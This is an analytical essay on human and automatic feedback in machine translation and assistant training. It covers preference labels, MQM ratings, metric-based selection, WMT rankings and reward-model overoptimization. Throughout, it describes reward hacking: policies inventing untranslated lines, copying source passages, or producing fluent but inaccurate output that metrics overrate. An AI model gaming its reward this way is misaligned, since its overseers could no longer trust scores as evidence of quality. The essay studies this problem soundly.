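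A shared preference for literal translations among raters is worse for training than random mistakes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the data grow, but a scorer trained on ratings that favor literal translations will also score them higher, and a policy trained on that scorer will produce more of them. Freitag and colleagues treat MQM ratings as the correct answer, though, and professional translators may also share tastes that ordinary readers don't.

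*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd raters used older, weaker translation systems. As the systems improved, their remaining errors became harder for non-experts to notice. Gehrmann describes a similar problem for assistants. He writes that existing metrics and reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can improve them further, and he cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make errors harder for people to detect. But experts who can judge long responses are hard to hire.

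### What a single choice records

Preference labels usually come from people like InstructGPT's contractors or the users of Chatbot Arena. Suppose a rater compares two translations of a German dosage instruction: "Take thirteen drops daily, except on Sunday." and "Thirty drops are to be taken on every day that is not a Sunday." A rater who checks the German will choose the second, which is clumsy but has the right dose, while one who doesn't may well choose the first, despite its dangerous error. The translations differ in dose, word order and length, but the record contains only the rater's choice, not which difference decided it. A reward model can infer this only from many other pairs in which these features vary separately.

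Choices depend less than scores on how harsh the rater is. Freitag and colleagues gave their annotators roughly equal amounts of work, yet average scores for Chinese-to-English translations ranged from 3.50 for the most lenient annotator to 6.27 for the most severe. Training a scorer to predict these numbers requires dealing with that difference. But when one person judges both translations, severity has little effect on which one wins. Preferences also work for a joke or a eulogy, where a list of error types would be hard to write.

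Published agreement figures seem to favor preferences. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, whereas Tan and Monz put typical agreement between MQM annotators at 0.2 to 0.45. The second figure is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, and it isn't on the same scale. In its simplest form,

τ = (C − D) / N

where C is the number of pairs that two annotators put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and N is the number of all pairs. If they agree on seven pairs out of ten and disagree on three, percentage agreement is 70% and tau is 0.4. By this formula, 72.6% agreement would be a tau of 0.45, right at the top of the MQM range.

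Even this conversion is unreliable when there are ties. Suppose the same two annotators also compare ten pairs in which neither finds any error in either translation. Tau falls to 4/20, or 0.2. Percentage agreement rises to 85% if ties count as agreement and stays at 70% if the researchers leave ties out. Good translations produce many such ties, and other versions of tau treat ties differently.

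Agreement between raters also depends on how difficult the pairs are. Suppose two raters each independently pick the better text in 95% of easy pairs, where the gap in quality is large, and in 60% of hard pairs, where it is small. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the easy pairs and 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the hard ones. Strong systems often produce translations of a sentence that are nearly equal in quality, while two assistant responses can differ in almost every way. The published figures therefore don't establish which kind of label is noisier.

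A better comparison would have the same people label the same kind of text in both ways. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did this for answers to factual questions. They report that workers agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better, and attribute this to the error types being more concretely defined. Workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained one.

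Noisy marks can still give reliable averages. Freitag and colleagues estimated that closely matching their full ranking (an expected tau of 0.9) would take 951 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

### Training a metric on pairs instead of scores

Tan and Monz built their metric, ReMedy, to avoid predicting noisy ratings directly. Other developers rescale each rating to correct for harsh and lenient annotators, but Tan and Monz cite evidence that this improves the scoring of individual segments and can worsen the ranking of systems. They instead paired translations of the same sentence whose ratings differed by at least 25 points out of 100, or by just 0.1 points under MQM. The loss for each pair is

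L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m) + 0.1 × P

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the metric's scores for the preferred and rejected translations, m is the margin and P is the penalty on extreme scores.

The margin is the difference between the two human ratings. If one translation has a minor error and the other a major one, their MQM scores are 1 and 5 and the margin is 4. When the metric's scores differ by 1, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31, but with this margin it is 3.05, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. A bare preference doesn't record how much better the preferred translation is, and the margin restores some of that information.

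P is 0 for scores between −3 and 3, and outside that range it is the square of the score's distance from the nearer limit. Tan and Monz trained a version with two billion parameters to see what each part contributed. System-level accuracy is how often the metric ranks two translation systems in the same order as the human ratings do, and segment-level accuracy is how often it does so for two translations of the same segment.

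| Training of ReMedy-2B | System-level accuracy (%) | Segment-level accuracy (%) | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss only | 79.6 | 52.2 | 17.18 | 5.37 |
| With penalty | 90.9 | 54.9 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| With penalty and margin | 89.8 | 55.2 | 1.93 | 0.63 |

Without the penalty, the scores grew very large. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so Tan and Monz's explanation that raising all the scores reduces it can't be quite right. Widening the gap between the preferred translation's score and the other's does reduce the loss, however wide the gap already is. A gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, a gap of 5 gives 0.0067 and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005. The network can therefore keep spreading its scores apart, as the standard deviation of 5.37 suggests it did, and nothing in the loss keeps their average near zero.

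With the penalty, stretching the scores apart no longer lowers the total loss. If the rejected translation scores 0 and the preferred one moves from 3 to 5, the Bradley–Terry loss falls by 0.04 but the penalty rises by 0.4.

Adding the margin, meaning how much better one translation was than the other, helped much less. It raised segment-level accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered system-level accuracy by 1.1, so it added almost nothing to knowing which translation was better. This is slight evidence against the value of finer labels, at least for accuracy on the output of ordinary systems.

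To compare ReMedy with regression, Tan and Monz trained another version on XLM-R, the pretrained network under COMET. It reached 85.8% at the system level and 55.4% at the segment level, while COMET reached 82.8% and 54.5%. (They give the system-level gain as 2.6 points, but the difference between these figures is 3.0.) The two metrics differ in more than the loss, because ReMedy encodes the source, reference and translation together as one text, which lets the network compare their words directly, whereas COMET encodes each one separately and then compares the results.

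Every pair in ReMedy comes from ratings, not from people choosing between two translations, so the experiment tests the loss and not the kind of label. If direct choices contain different biases from ratings, for example because a longer text looks better beside a shorter one, this experiment couldn't detect them.

Tan and Monz also used ReMedy as a reward. They trained ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, on an existing set of sentences with three translations each (the reference, GPT-4's version and ALMA's own). They scored the translations with a metric and used the scores to guide a form of preference training. When ReMedy replaced XCOMET as the scorer, BLEU rose from 28.6 to 29.8 on the 2022 test set and from 28.0 to 29.4 on the 2023 set. Scores on the learned metrics, including XCOMET, rose by 0.5 points or less. ReMedy seems slightly better than XCOMET at ranking three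 reasonable translations. But the candidates were fixed before training, so ALMA could not search for text that ReMedy overrates.

### A reward model that was 99.5% accurate

*RIVAL* describes what happened when a policy did have that opportunity. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese video company Bilibili, wanted to translate colloquial subtitles into English but had no human translations to learn from. They had both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, the model they planned to train, translate the subtitles, and they labeled GPT-4o's version as the better one in every pair. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs using the Bradley–Terry loss, and it scored GPT-4o's version higher 99.5% of the time.

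No reward model trained on real human preferences gets close to that figure, because people don't agree nearly that often. This task was easier because each label recorded which model had written the text. Any habit that GPT-4o had and Qwen lacked, even in punctuation or phrasing, was enough to get the answer right.

The researchers trained Qwen against this reward model using GRPO, with 16 outputs per prompt and no KL penalty. The reward rose steadily and the outputs stayed a normal length, but Qwen began to translate lines that weren't in the source. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy ratings, from 1 to 4, and CometKiwi scores.

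| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.52 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.9 |
| GRPO, original reward model | 2.69 | 65.2 |
| GRPO, reward model retrained once | 3.28 | 66.3 |
| GRPO, reward model retrained twice | 3.06 | 66.5 |

GPT-4o isn't a neutral judge, because it wrote the translations used as the target, which it rated 3.99 for accuracy. It also rated three other qualities, but the averages in the paper don't match the separate ratings, so it is safer to rely on accuracy alone.

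Reinforcement learning with the original reward model did worse than imitating GPT-4o. *RIVAL* explains that the reward model had learned to distinguish GPT-4o's text from the untrained Qwen's, but the policy soon stopped writing like the untrained Qwen. None of the training pairs taught the reward model to reject a fluent translation with an invented line.

To fix this, they retrained the reward model after each round of GRPO, using new translations from the current policy labeled as worse than GPT-4o's. Accuracy rose to 3.28, then fell to 3.06 in the following round even though the CometKiwi score still rose.

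For news and similar text with reference translations, they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. English-to-Chinese BLEU then rose from 34.8 to 39.4, whereas it had fallen from 33.3 to 30.1 over three rounds without this addition. The gain is unsurprising because the policy was partly optimizing BLEU, but CometKiwi also finished slightly higher, at 72.6 compared with 71.9.

*RIVAL* provides little evidence about human preferences, since a person would sometimes have chosen Qwen's version. It does clearly show that high test accuracy can mislead. The reward model scored 99.5% on text like its training data, but that accuracy didn't carry over to the text the policy learned to write. New labels helped, though they were as crude as the original ones, because they were for the current policy's output.

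### Error marks for an assistant's answers

Wu and colleagues tried to give a language model the kind of feedback that translators give. They used T5-large, a small model by current standards, and questions that came with passages containing the answer. They trained a separate reward model for each of the three kinds of error that workers marked. The first checks every clause for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, the second checks every sentence for false or unverifiable claims, and the third scores the whole answer for missing information.

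The relevance model gives +1 for each clause without an error and −1 for each clause with one, and the factual model scores sentences the same way. Wu and colleagues multiplied the relevance reward by 0.3, the factual reward by 0.5 and the completeness score by 0.3. If one of an answer's four clauses is irrelevant and one of its two sentences is false, the total relevance reward is 0.3 × (3 − 1) = 0.6 and the total factual reward is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. The training algorithm receives each reward at the end of the clause or sentence it concerns, so each penalty is tied to the text that contains the error.

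For comparison, Wu and colleagues also had the same workers choose between answers, and trained an ordinary preference reward model on their choices. Marking one answer took about six minutes per question, as did comparing four answers in pairs. The preference model predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time. The completeness model reached 70.9% accuracy on its own pairs, and the factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly.

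Human raters then compared the two trained policies on 200 questions. The policy trained on error marks gave more complete answers than the policy trained on preferences in 19.5% of cases and less complete answers in 9.5%. It also made fewer factual errors and included less irrelevant material. But raters preferred its answers overall in only 30.5% of cases, against 24.5% for the other policy, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison was also a weak test, because the preference model used to train the other policy was close to guessing. The results suggest that, with a few thousand examples and a fixed amount of work, error marks produced a usable reward and preferences barely did.

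The most useful results on reward hacking come from removing one reward model at a time. The table gives the share of clauses or sentences in which the relevance and factual models detected no error.

| Rewards used | Average length | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 44.3 |
| No relevance reward | 179 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 38.5 |
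| No factual reward | 78 | 0.72 | 0.64 | −0.18 | 43.2 |
| No completeness reward | 94 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 43.6 |

In Wu and colleagues' scheme, only the relevance reward stops the policy from adding ever more correct text. Without it, the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers. This is unsurprising, since every sentence that passes the factual check adds 0.5 to the reward, and a copied sentence is very likely to pass. MQM, by contrast, only subtracts points, and a translator who adds a true but unrequested sentence has made an error.

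So these error-specific reward models were easy to exploit too. They worked together because they had opposite weaknesses, as the completeness model scored long answers higher and the relevance model scored short ones higher. Answer length therefore depended on how the models were weighted. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, the average length rose from 75 to 110.

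A separate experiment on toxic language isolates the effect of placing the reward more precisely. Perspective, an existing classifier of toxic text, scored the output. One version of GPT-2 received a single reward at the end of its output. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before that sentence minus the score after it. The second version learned faster and ended with a toxicity score of 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the first.

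But the sentence rewards add up to a constant minus the toxicity of the whole text, because the intermediate scores cancel. This total differs from the single reward only by a constant. Text that Perspective scores as less toxic than it is therefore gets just as much reward as before, and precise placement only helps the policy find high-scoring text sooner. Perspective also supplied the final toxicity scores, so those scores wouldn't have revealed a flaw in it.

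### Rubrics as error marks written in advance

Developers of newer assistants often have a language model check each response against a rubric. Gehrmann notes that Google mentions rubric-based scoring, alongside learned reward models, as important in training Gemini 2.5. He compares rubrics to the narrow aspects of quality that metrics have long measured and warns that rubrics depend on clear definitions. Researchers define even a common term such as "hallucination rate" in very different ways.

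A rubric, like MQM, breaks a judgment into parts, but the expert who writes it has to guess in advance what might go wrong, whereas an MQM annotator reads the actual translation and can mark an error that nobody anticipated. For a question about a child's fever, a doctor might award 3 points for saying when to seek help and 2 for giving the dose by weight, and take off 4 for recommending aspirin. A response that includes both pieces of advice and then invents a drug interaction would get full marks. The positive points also reward coverage, much as Wu and colleagues' completeness model did, so a response can score well by listing every plausible piece of advice unless some criterion penalizes it.

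Detailed criteria may delay overoptimization, but the peak and decline reported in *Chasing the Tail* and *Rubric Dropout* show that they don't prevent it.

### Rare errors and invisible ones

MQM has a category for nearly every exploit in the earlier translation experiments. An annotator would mark the invented advice in the whisky heading as an addition and the hotel review as a non-translation, which carries the maximum penalty of 25 points. If people had scored those outputs under MQM, the hacking would have failed immediately. Yet when He and colleagues used a metric trained on MQM scores as a reward, the translation model overoptimized it, as it did the other metrics.

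One likely reason is that annotators rarely see such errors. In Freitag and colleagues' counts, non-translations made up 0.2% of all errors from English to German and less than 0.05% from Chinese to English. Additions made up 1.8% and 0.9%, and the human translators lost several times more points for them than the machines did. Marking the same translations in more detail wouldn't supply more examples of these errors.

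ReMedy has the same gap. Tan and Monz tested it on ACES, a collection of deliberately flawed translations, where 1 means that a metric always rates the good translation higher, 0 is chance and −1 means that it always rates the flawed one higher. On translations into the wrong language, the largest ReMedy scored 0.31 with a reference. Without one, which is the setup closest to an assistant's reward model, it scored 0.04, or about chance. COMET did worse, at −0.32, but chrF, which only counts matching characters, scored 0.69. Tan and Monz suggest adding artificial examples of the error to the training data, which again would change the texts used for training rather than how people label them.

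The evidence so far therefore supports finer labels mainly as a way to get more accuracy on ordinary outputs from the same amount of work. The expert error marks that assistant training lacks seem to give translation metrics little protection. This weakens one reason for thinking that a comparison with translation makes assistant training look safer than it is.

The labelers' expertise may matter more than how detailed their labels are, because a policy can also exploit human mistakes. A reward model that was not trained on hotel reviews needs new examples, which almost anyone could label. But when raters favor literal translations or overlook a wrong dose, their labels are wrong, and collecting more from the same people trains the reward model to make the same mistake. A professional's judgment protects against this kind of hacking, whether it is recorded as an error mark, a rating or a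 choice between two texts.

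## Choosing among 128 translations and asking expert judges

Professional translators can also check translations after a metric has chosen them. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used many metrics to choose among 128 translations of each text. The chosen translations scored much higher on the neural metrics than the system's ordinary output. But the professionals who marked the errors found no improvement when a single metric had made the choice.

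### Two ways to choose

QE selection keeps the candidate that seems to fit the source best, while MBR decoding keeps the one most similar to the other candidates. Suppose a system produces three candidate translations of "Der Zug fährt um halb acht" ("The train leaves at 7:30"). The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | QE score | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C | MBR average |
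|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The train leaves at half past seven. | 0.84 | – | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.825 |
| B. The train departs at 7:30. | 0.80 | 0.80 | – | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C. The train leaves at half past eight. | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.60 | – | 0.725 |

The QE metric picks C, which is fluent but gives a time an hour too late. The metric fails to detect the error in translating "halb acht", which means "half past seven" but looks like "half past eight". MBR picks A because it has the same meaning as B and almost the same wording as C.

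MBR protects against a mistake only if the mistake is uncommon among the candidates. If B had been "The train departs at 8:30", the scores of A and C against B would change places, C would average 0.825, and MBR would choose a translation with the wrong time. MBR also needs a metric to compare candidates, so a flaw in the metric can still determine which one it chooses.

### What the experts found

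Kovacs and colleagues sampled the 128 translations from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model. Their baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next piece of text at every step. Picking the best of 128 is fairly mild optimization, with a KL divergence of at most about 3.9 nats from the model's ordinary samples.

Choosing among the 128 translations by MetricX score lowered the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.656. Several other neural metrics also improved, but the character-matching score chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

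Professional annotators then used MQM to rate the translations of 400 source segments in each of six language pairs. They found selection with a single metric no better than greedy decoding, even though MetricX scores had indicated that more than half of the errors were gone and scores from other neural metrics had also seemed to show an improvement.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection favors translations that are fluent but inaccurate. In MQM terms, such translations have fewer grammar and style errors but more mistranslations and omissions. This fits the results from sentinel metrics, which showed how well a scorer can do using only the translation's wording. The 128 candidates from a strong model will usually include several fluent translations, not all of them accurate.

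Only one annotator rated each translation, and by Freitag and colleagues' estimates of how many ratings a reliable ranking takes, a study of 400 segments per language pair could easily miss a small benefit, so "no better" here means that the experts detected no gain. But the study was sensitive enough to detect one when Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by each of several metrics, averaged the ranks, and kept the candidate with the best average. The experts rated these translations significantly better than the greedy ones.

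### Studies in which people preferred the selected translation

The finding about single metrics was surprising because people had usually liked MBR output. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) cites four papers from 2022 and 2023 for the claim that MBR consistently beats ordinary decoding in human evaluations.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) reports a later experiment that supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5 models of five sizes translated from English to Japanese, and the researchers chose among 1,024 candidates. Four bilingual annotators scored 50 segments per model size from 0 to 100.

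| Model size (parameters) | One candidate | Chosen from 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human translations scored 73.5. BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, moved in the opposite direction from the annotators' scores, so the drop in chrF that Kovacs and colleagues saw does not prove that anything went wrong.

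The pattern in the last column may explain most of the disagreement. A small model's candidates range from garbled to good, and almost any competent metric can separate them. A strong model's candidates are nearly equal in quality, so more of the difference between their scores comes from noise or a quirk of the metric. The systems in the 2022 papers were also much weaker than Gemini. The 72-billion model's gain of 5.2 points counts slightly against this explanation, though with 50 segments it could be partly chance.

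If that is right, the benefit of choosing with a fixed metric should shrink as the models improve, unless the metric improves as well.

### Why a second metric is not an independent check

The usual precaution is to choose with one metric and evaluate with another. It works if the two metrics make unrelated errors.

In the noise example near the beginning, an output that scored 2 points above average was only 1 point above average in quality. A second, equally noisy scorer whose errors have a correlation of ρ with the first scorer's would give the same output an expected score of 1 + ρ. If the errors are unrelated, the expected score is 1, which matches the output's quality. If the correlation is 0.6, the expected score is 1.6, and more than a third of that apparent gain is error. This is still closer to the truth than the first scorer's 2, but a developer can't tell how much closer without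 knowing ρ.

Two good metrics can share the same flaw. Liu and colleagues give the example of an English sentence about gymnastics that a model had to translate into Chinese. A translation into Korean instead scored 97.9 out of 100 on xCOMET and −2.36 on MetricX, where 0 is perfect, so checking one metric against the other would not have caught the error. The scores diverged for a Chinese translation that went on to add material about athletes not worrying about safety. It scored −2.05 on MetricX, better than the Korean version, but only 81.1 on xCOMET.

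Pombal and colleagues call the general problem metric interference, which arises whenever a metric influences translations that the same metric or a related one later evaluates. They tested it by sampling 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and choosing among them with MBR. The table gives their results for English to Chinese, where the effects were largest.

| Choice made by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX error |
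|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 | 1.29 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.5 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 81.2 | 1.42 |

Each metric gave its best score to the translations selected with it. Selecting with COMET also improved the CometKiwi and MetricX scores but slightly lowered the BLEURT score. In the other three translation directions tested, the neural metrics all agreed on whether MBR had helped. When two ordinary systems differ by more than one COMET point, people normally prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues doubt that this holds for translations selected with COMET.

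When Pombal and colleagues compared greedy translations from Tower's 70-billion-parameter version and the smaller one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. When they compared translations selected with COMET to the same model's greedy output, agreement fell to about 63%, and COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly a third of sentences. They found a similar distortion between COMET and human scores, using ratings from WMT 2024. So most of the selections were unremarkable, but a minority made COMET an unreliable measure of the whole set.

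Language models used as judges had the same problem, which makes the result more relevant to assistant training. When the judge Prometheus 2 was used to choose Chinese-to-English translations, its own score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. The score from a second judge, InstructScore, improved slightly.

Using the metric only to filter training data caused less trouble. Pombal and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 examples chosen from 10 million, either at random or by a QE metric. Choosing with CometKiwi raised every score they measured, including chrF and BLEU. But on each of the three metrics they tried, the highest-scoring model was the one trained on examples chosen by that same metric, so the scores couldn't show which metric was the best filter.

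They correct the compromised score by training a regression model to predict COMET from several other metrics, using translations that no metric has influenced. The model then predicts a COMET score for each suspect translation from its scores on those other metrics. They tested this method on comparisons between a Tower system that had used COMET for MBR and its rivals at WMT 2024, measuring how closely the confidence of each metric's rankings matched that of the human rankings.

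| Scorer | All system pairs | Pairs of strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, which had made the choices | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| Corrected COMET | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction hardly matters, but switching to xCOMET or MetricX, as a careful developer would, gave slightly worse agreement with people than staying with the compromised COMET.

### Systems tuned on metrics at WMT

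That Tower system came first in the 2024 automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but not in all of them when people judged the output. Unbabel, the company behind both Tower and COMET, employs several of the researchers who reported this result.

The following year, the organizers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking might favor systems that use QE or MBR to choose their output, and said that the human ranking would replace it. They had tried to make the automatic ranking robust by averaging five scorers: MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two language models that judged translations without a reference.

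*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human results. Shy-hunyuan-MT had led the automatic ranking in all but one of the language pairs. Its developers had trained it with GRPO, using rewards from a larger version of xCOMET and from a language-model judge that used the same prompting method as the organizers' two judges. The table compares it with the best machine system in six of the 16 pairs that people evaluated. Annotators marked errors and then gave each segment a score from 0 to 100. A range in the table means the differences were too small to separate the systems. The human translation counts as an entrant.

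| From English to | Shy, automatic rank | Shy, human rank | Shy, human score | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Human judges ranked Shy level with the leader in only two of the 16 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues say that the metric rewards "may" explain the difference. They are right to be cautious, because they had no version of Shy without those rewards to compare it with. Shy was still the best entrant among models of up to 20 billion parameters in 10 pairs, and human judges placed it sixth or better in 13. The rewards may well have improved the translations by less than the scores suggested.

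The Arabic result probably has a different cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and QE metrics are likely to miss this kind of wrong-language error. Aya Expanse 8B, a general model that the organizers added for comparison, scored only 2.0. Shy's first place in the automatic ranking for Arabic shows how badly five scorers can fail together, but it doesn't show that training on a metric caused the failure.

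The human scores also have weaknesses. When several annotators scored the same segments, their scores had a correlation of 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. Professional human translations reached the leading group in only six of 15 pairs, which may reflect the annotators' tastes as well as the translators' mistakes.

In other metric-based training, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) used a QE metric in place of human preferences. Their paper, *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, reports that human evaluation confirmed the gains. A gain measured by a metric can be real, inflated or imaginary, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

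In 2025, WMT's organizers used automatic scores to choose which systems people would evaluate, with a target of 18 per language pair, so a metric-tuned system had a better chance of being chosen. For 2026, they planned to reduce the role of these scores further by having people evaluate every submission except obviously bad outliers. They also planned to have people compare translations with one another.

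*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a similar shift, to a round-robin vote that compares candidate translations in pairs. The team reports a much higher correlation with human judgments than standard selection methods have, though this is a claim about its own system.

### What an ensemble can and can't fix

The ensemble was the only selection method that clearly satisfied Kovacs and colleagues' experts. Suppose a translation with a mistake that reads fluently ranks 1st of 128 on one metric, 90th on a second and 80th on a third, for an average rank of 57. An accurate translation that ranks 12th, 9th and 15th averages 12 and easily beats it, although no metric ranked the accurate one first. If all three metrics fail to detect the mistake, the bad translation might rank 1st, 3rd and 2nd, and the ensemble will choose it.

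Averaging scores has the same limit. If k scorers have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair of them has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging five scorers reduces the variance to 20% of its original value if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 68% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, adding more scorers of the same kind cannot reduce the variance below 60%.

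The five scorers at WMT in 2025 often disagreed. For each paragraph, the organizers used each scorer's results to sort the systems into ten bands. In 24% of cases, two scorers put the same translation at least six bands apart. Even so, their average placed Shy far too high. Scorers can often disagree about ordinary translations and still share the scoring errors that an optimized system has learned to cause.

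Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models too, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained several reward models that differed only in their random starting points, and tried scoring responses by the average reward and by the lowest. If three reward models give one response 2.0, 1.8 and 0.1 and another 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, the average favors the first response, at 1.3 to 1.1, while the lowest score favors the second, at 1.0 to 0.1. Cautious rules like taking the lowest score almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

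These results are too optimistic for real assistants, because a larger reward model, instead of people, supplied both the training preferences and the final evaluation. The ensemble therefore had to handle errors that varied between reward models, but not a bias they had all learned from human raters.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) looked for errors shared by the reward models in an ensemble. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in the final training stage. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because in some cases every model in the ensemble had the same weakness and the policy exploited it.

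Translation developers can combine metrics from different laboratories, with different designs, some using a reference and some not, and they can add chrF, which is not trained on human ratings. An assistant developer who trains five reward models on one collection of preferences has much less variety to work with, so the success of Kovacs and colleagues' ensemble is too optimistic a guide to how well those five models would work together. The fairer comparison is with a set of scorers that differ in training data and method, such as a preference-trained reward model, a judge with a reference answer, and a program that checks citations.

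### Who checks the assistant

Experts discovered the gap between score and quality in translation because they are regularly paid to evaluate translations. At WMT, rival developers submit translations of the same new texts, the organizers arrange the annotation, and anyone can download the outputs and human ratings afterwards. A system optimized for COMET is therefore rated by people who have no connection with COMET.

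Parts of this routine also exist in assistant training. OpenAI's contractors compared the outputs of the trained InstructGPT policies, but they worked for the developer, and many of them had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model. Chatbot Arena is independent and compares assistants from rival developers, but its votes come from users, who don't have to know whether an answer is correct. Neither provides a public record, made by experts, of the errors a newly optimized assistant makes.

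Cost is one reason. For English to Japanese alone, WMT's annotators made 7,182 annotations in 2025, which took an average of 89 seconds each, or about 178 hours in total. Checking an assistant's long answers would also require different experts for each field.

Kovacs and colleagues found a fairly harmless failure. Choosing with a single metric wasted a great deal of computing, but the experts did not find the translations worse than before. A company that used a reward model to choose among an assistant's responses might do better, since those responses usually differ more in quality. But if it checked the results only with a second reward model trained on similar preferences, both scores could rise, as they did for MetricX and its relatives, and the company would have no way to know whether the answers had improved.

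## How hard each score is optimized

Kovacs and colleagues detected no harm from choosing among 128 translations, but stronger optimization could still do harm. In 2022, Gao and colleagues chose among as many as 60,000 assistant responses to a prompt, trained other policies with reinforcement learning, and measured when quality stopped rising and began to fall.

### A large reward model in place of people

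Locating that point takes more human judgments than researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and called it the gold model. They scored pairs of responses with it and recorded the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

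They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score minus the starting policy's average, so it is 0 before any optimization. The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how much the proxy's errors lower it. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy.

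If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n selection, the gold score is 0.75 at a KL divergence of 1 nat, peaks at 1 at 4 nats, then falls to 0.75 at 9 nats and 0 at 16. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n selection loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence of the peak. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gains disappear at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, so the decline is more gradual.

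Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support, because they chose it after seeing all the data. It also can't be right very close to the start of optimization, where its slope approaches infinity.

Larger proxies withstood optimization better. With reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size and only β fell as they grew, so a larger reward model mainly reduced the decline in score. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. A policy with six billion parameters gained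 less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that their setup doesn't capture mismatches between the labels and what people want. A human labeler may choose a response that only appears right, but in their experiment the gold model's score is correct by definition.

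In one of the paper's examples, the gold model scores a wrong answer above the right one. The policy was asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the proxy scored the correct answer, "A sponge", highest. Among 100, it scored a response about a tornado highest, and among 30,000, one about a pothole. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48, the tornado −0.34 and the pothole 0.55. A curve based on human intent could therefore peak earlier than the published one.

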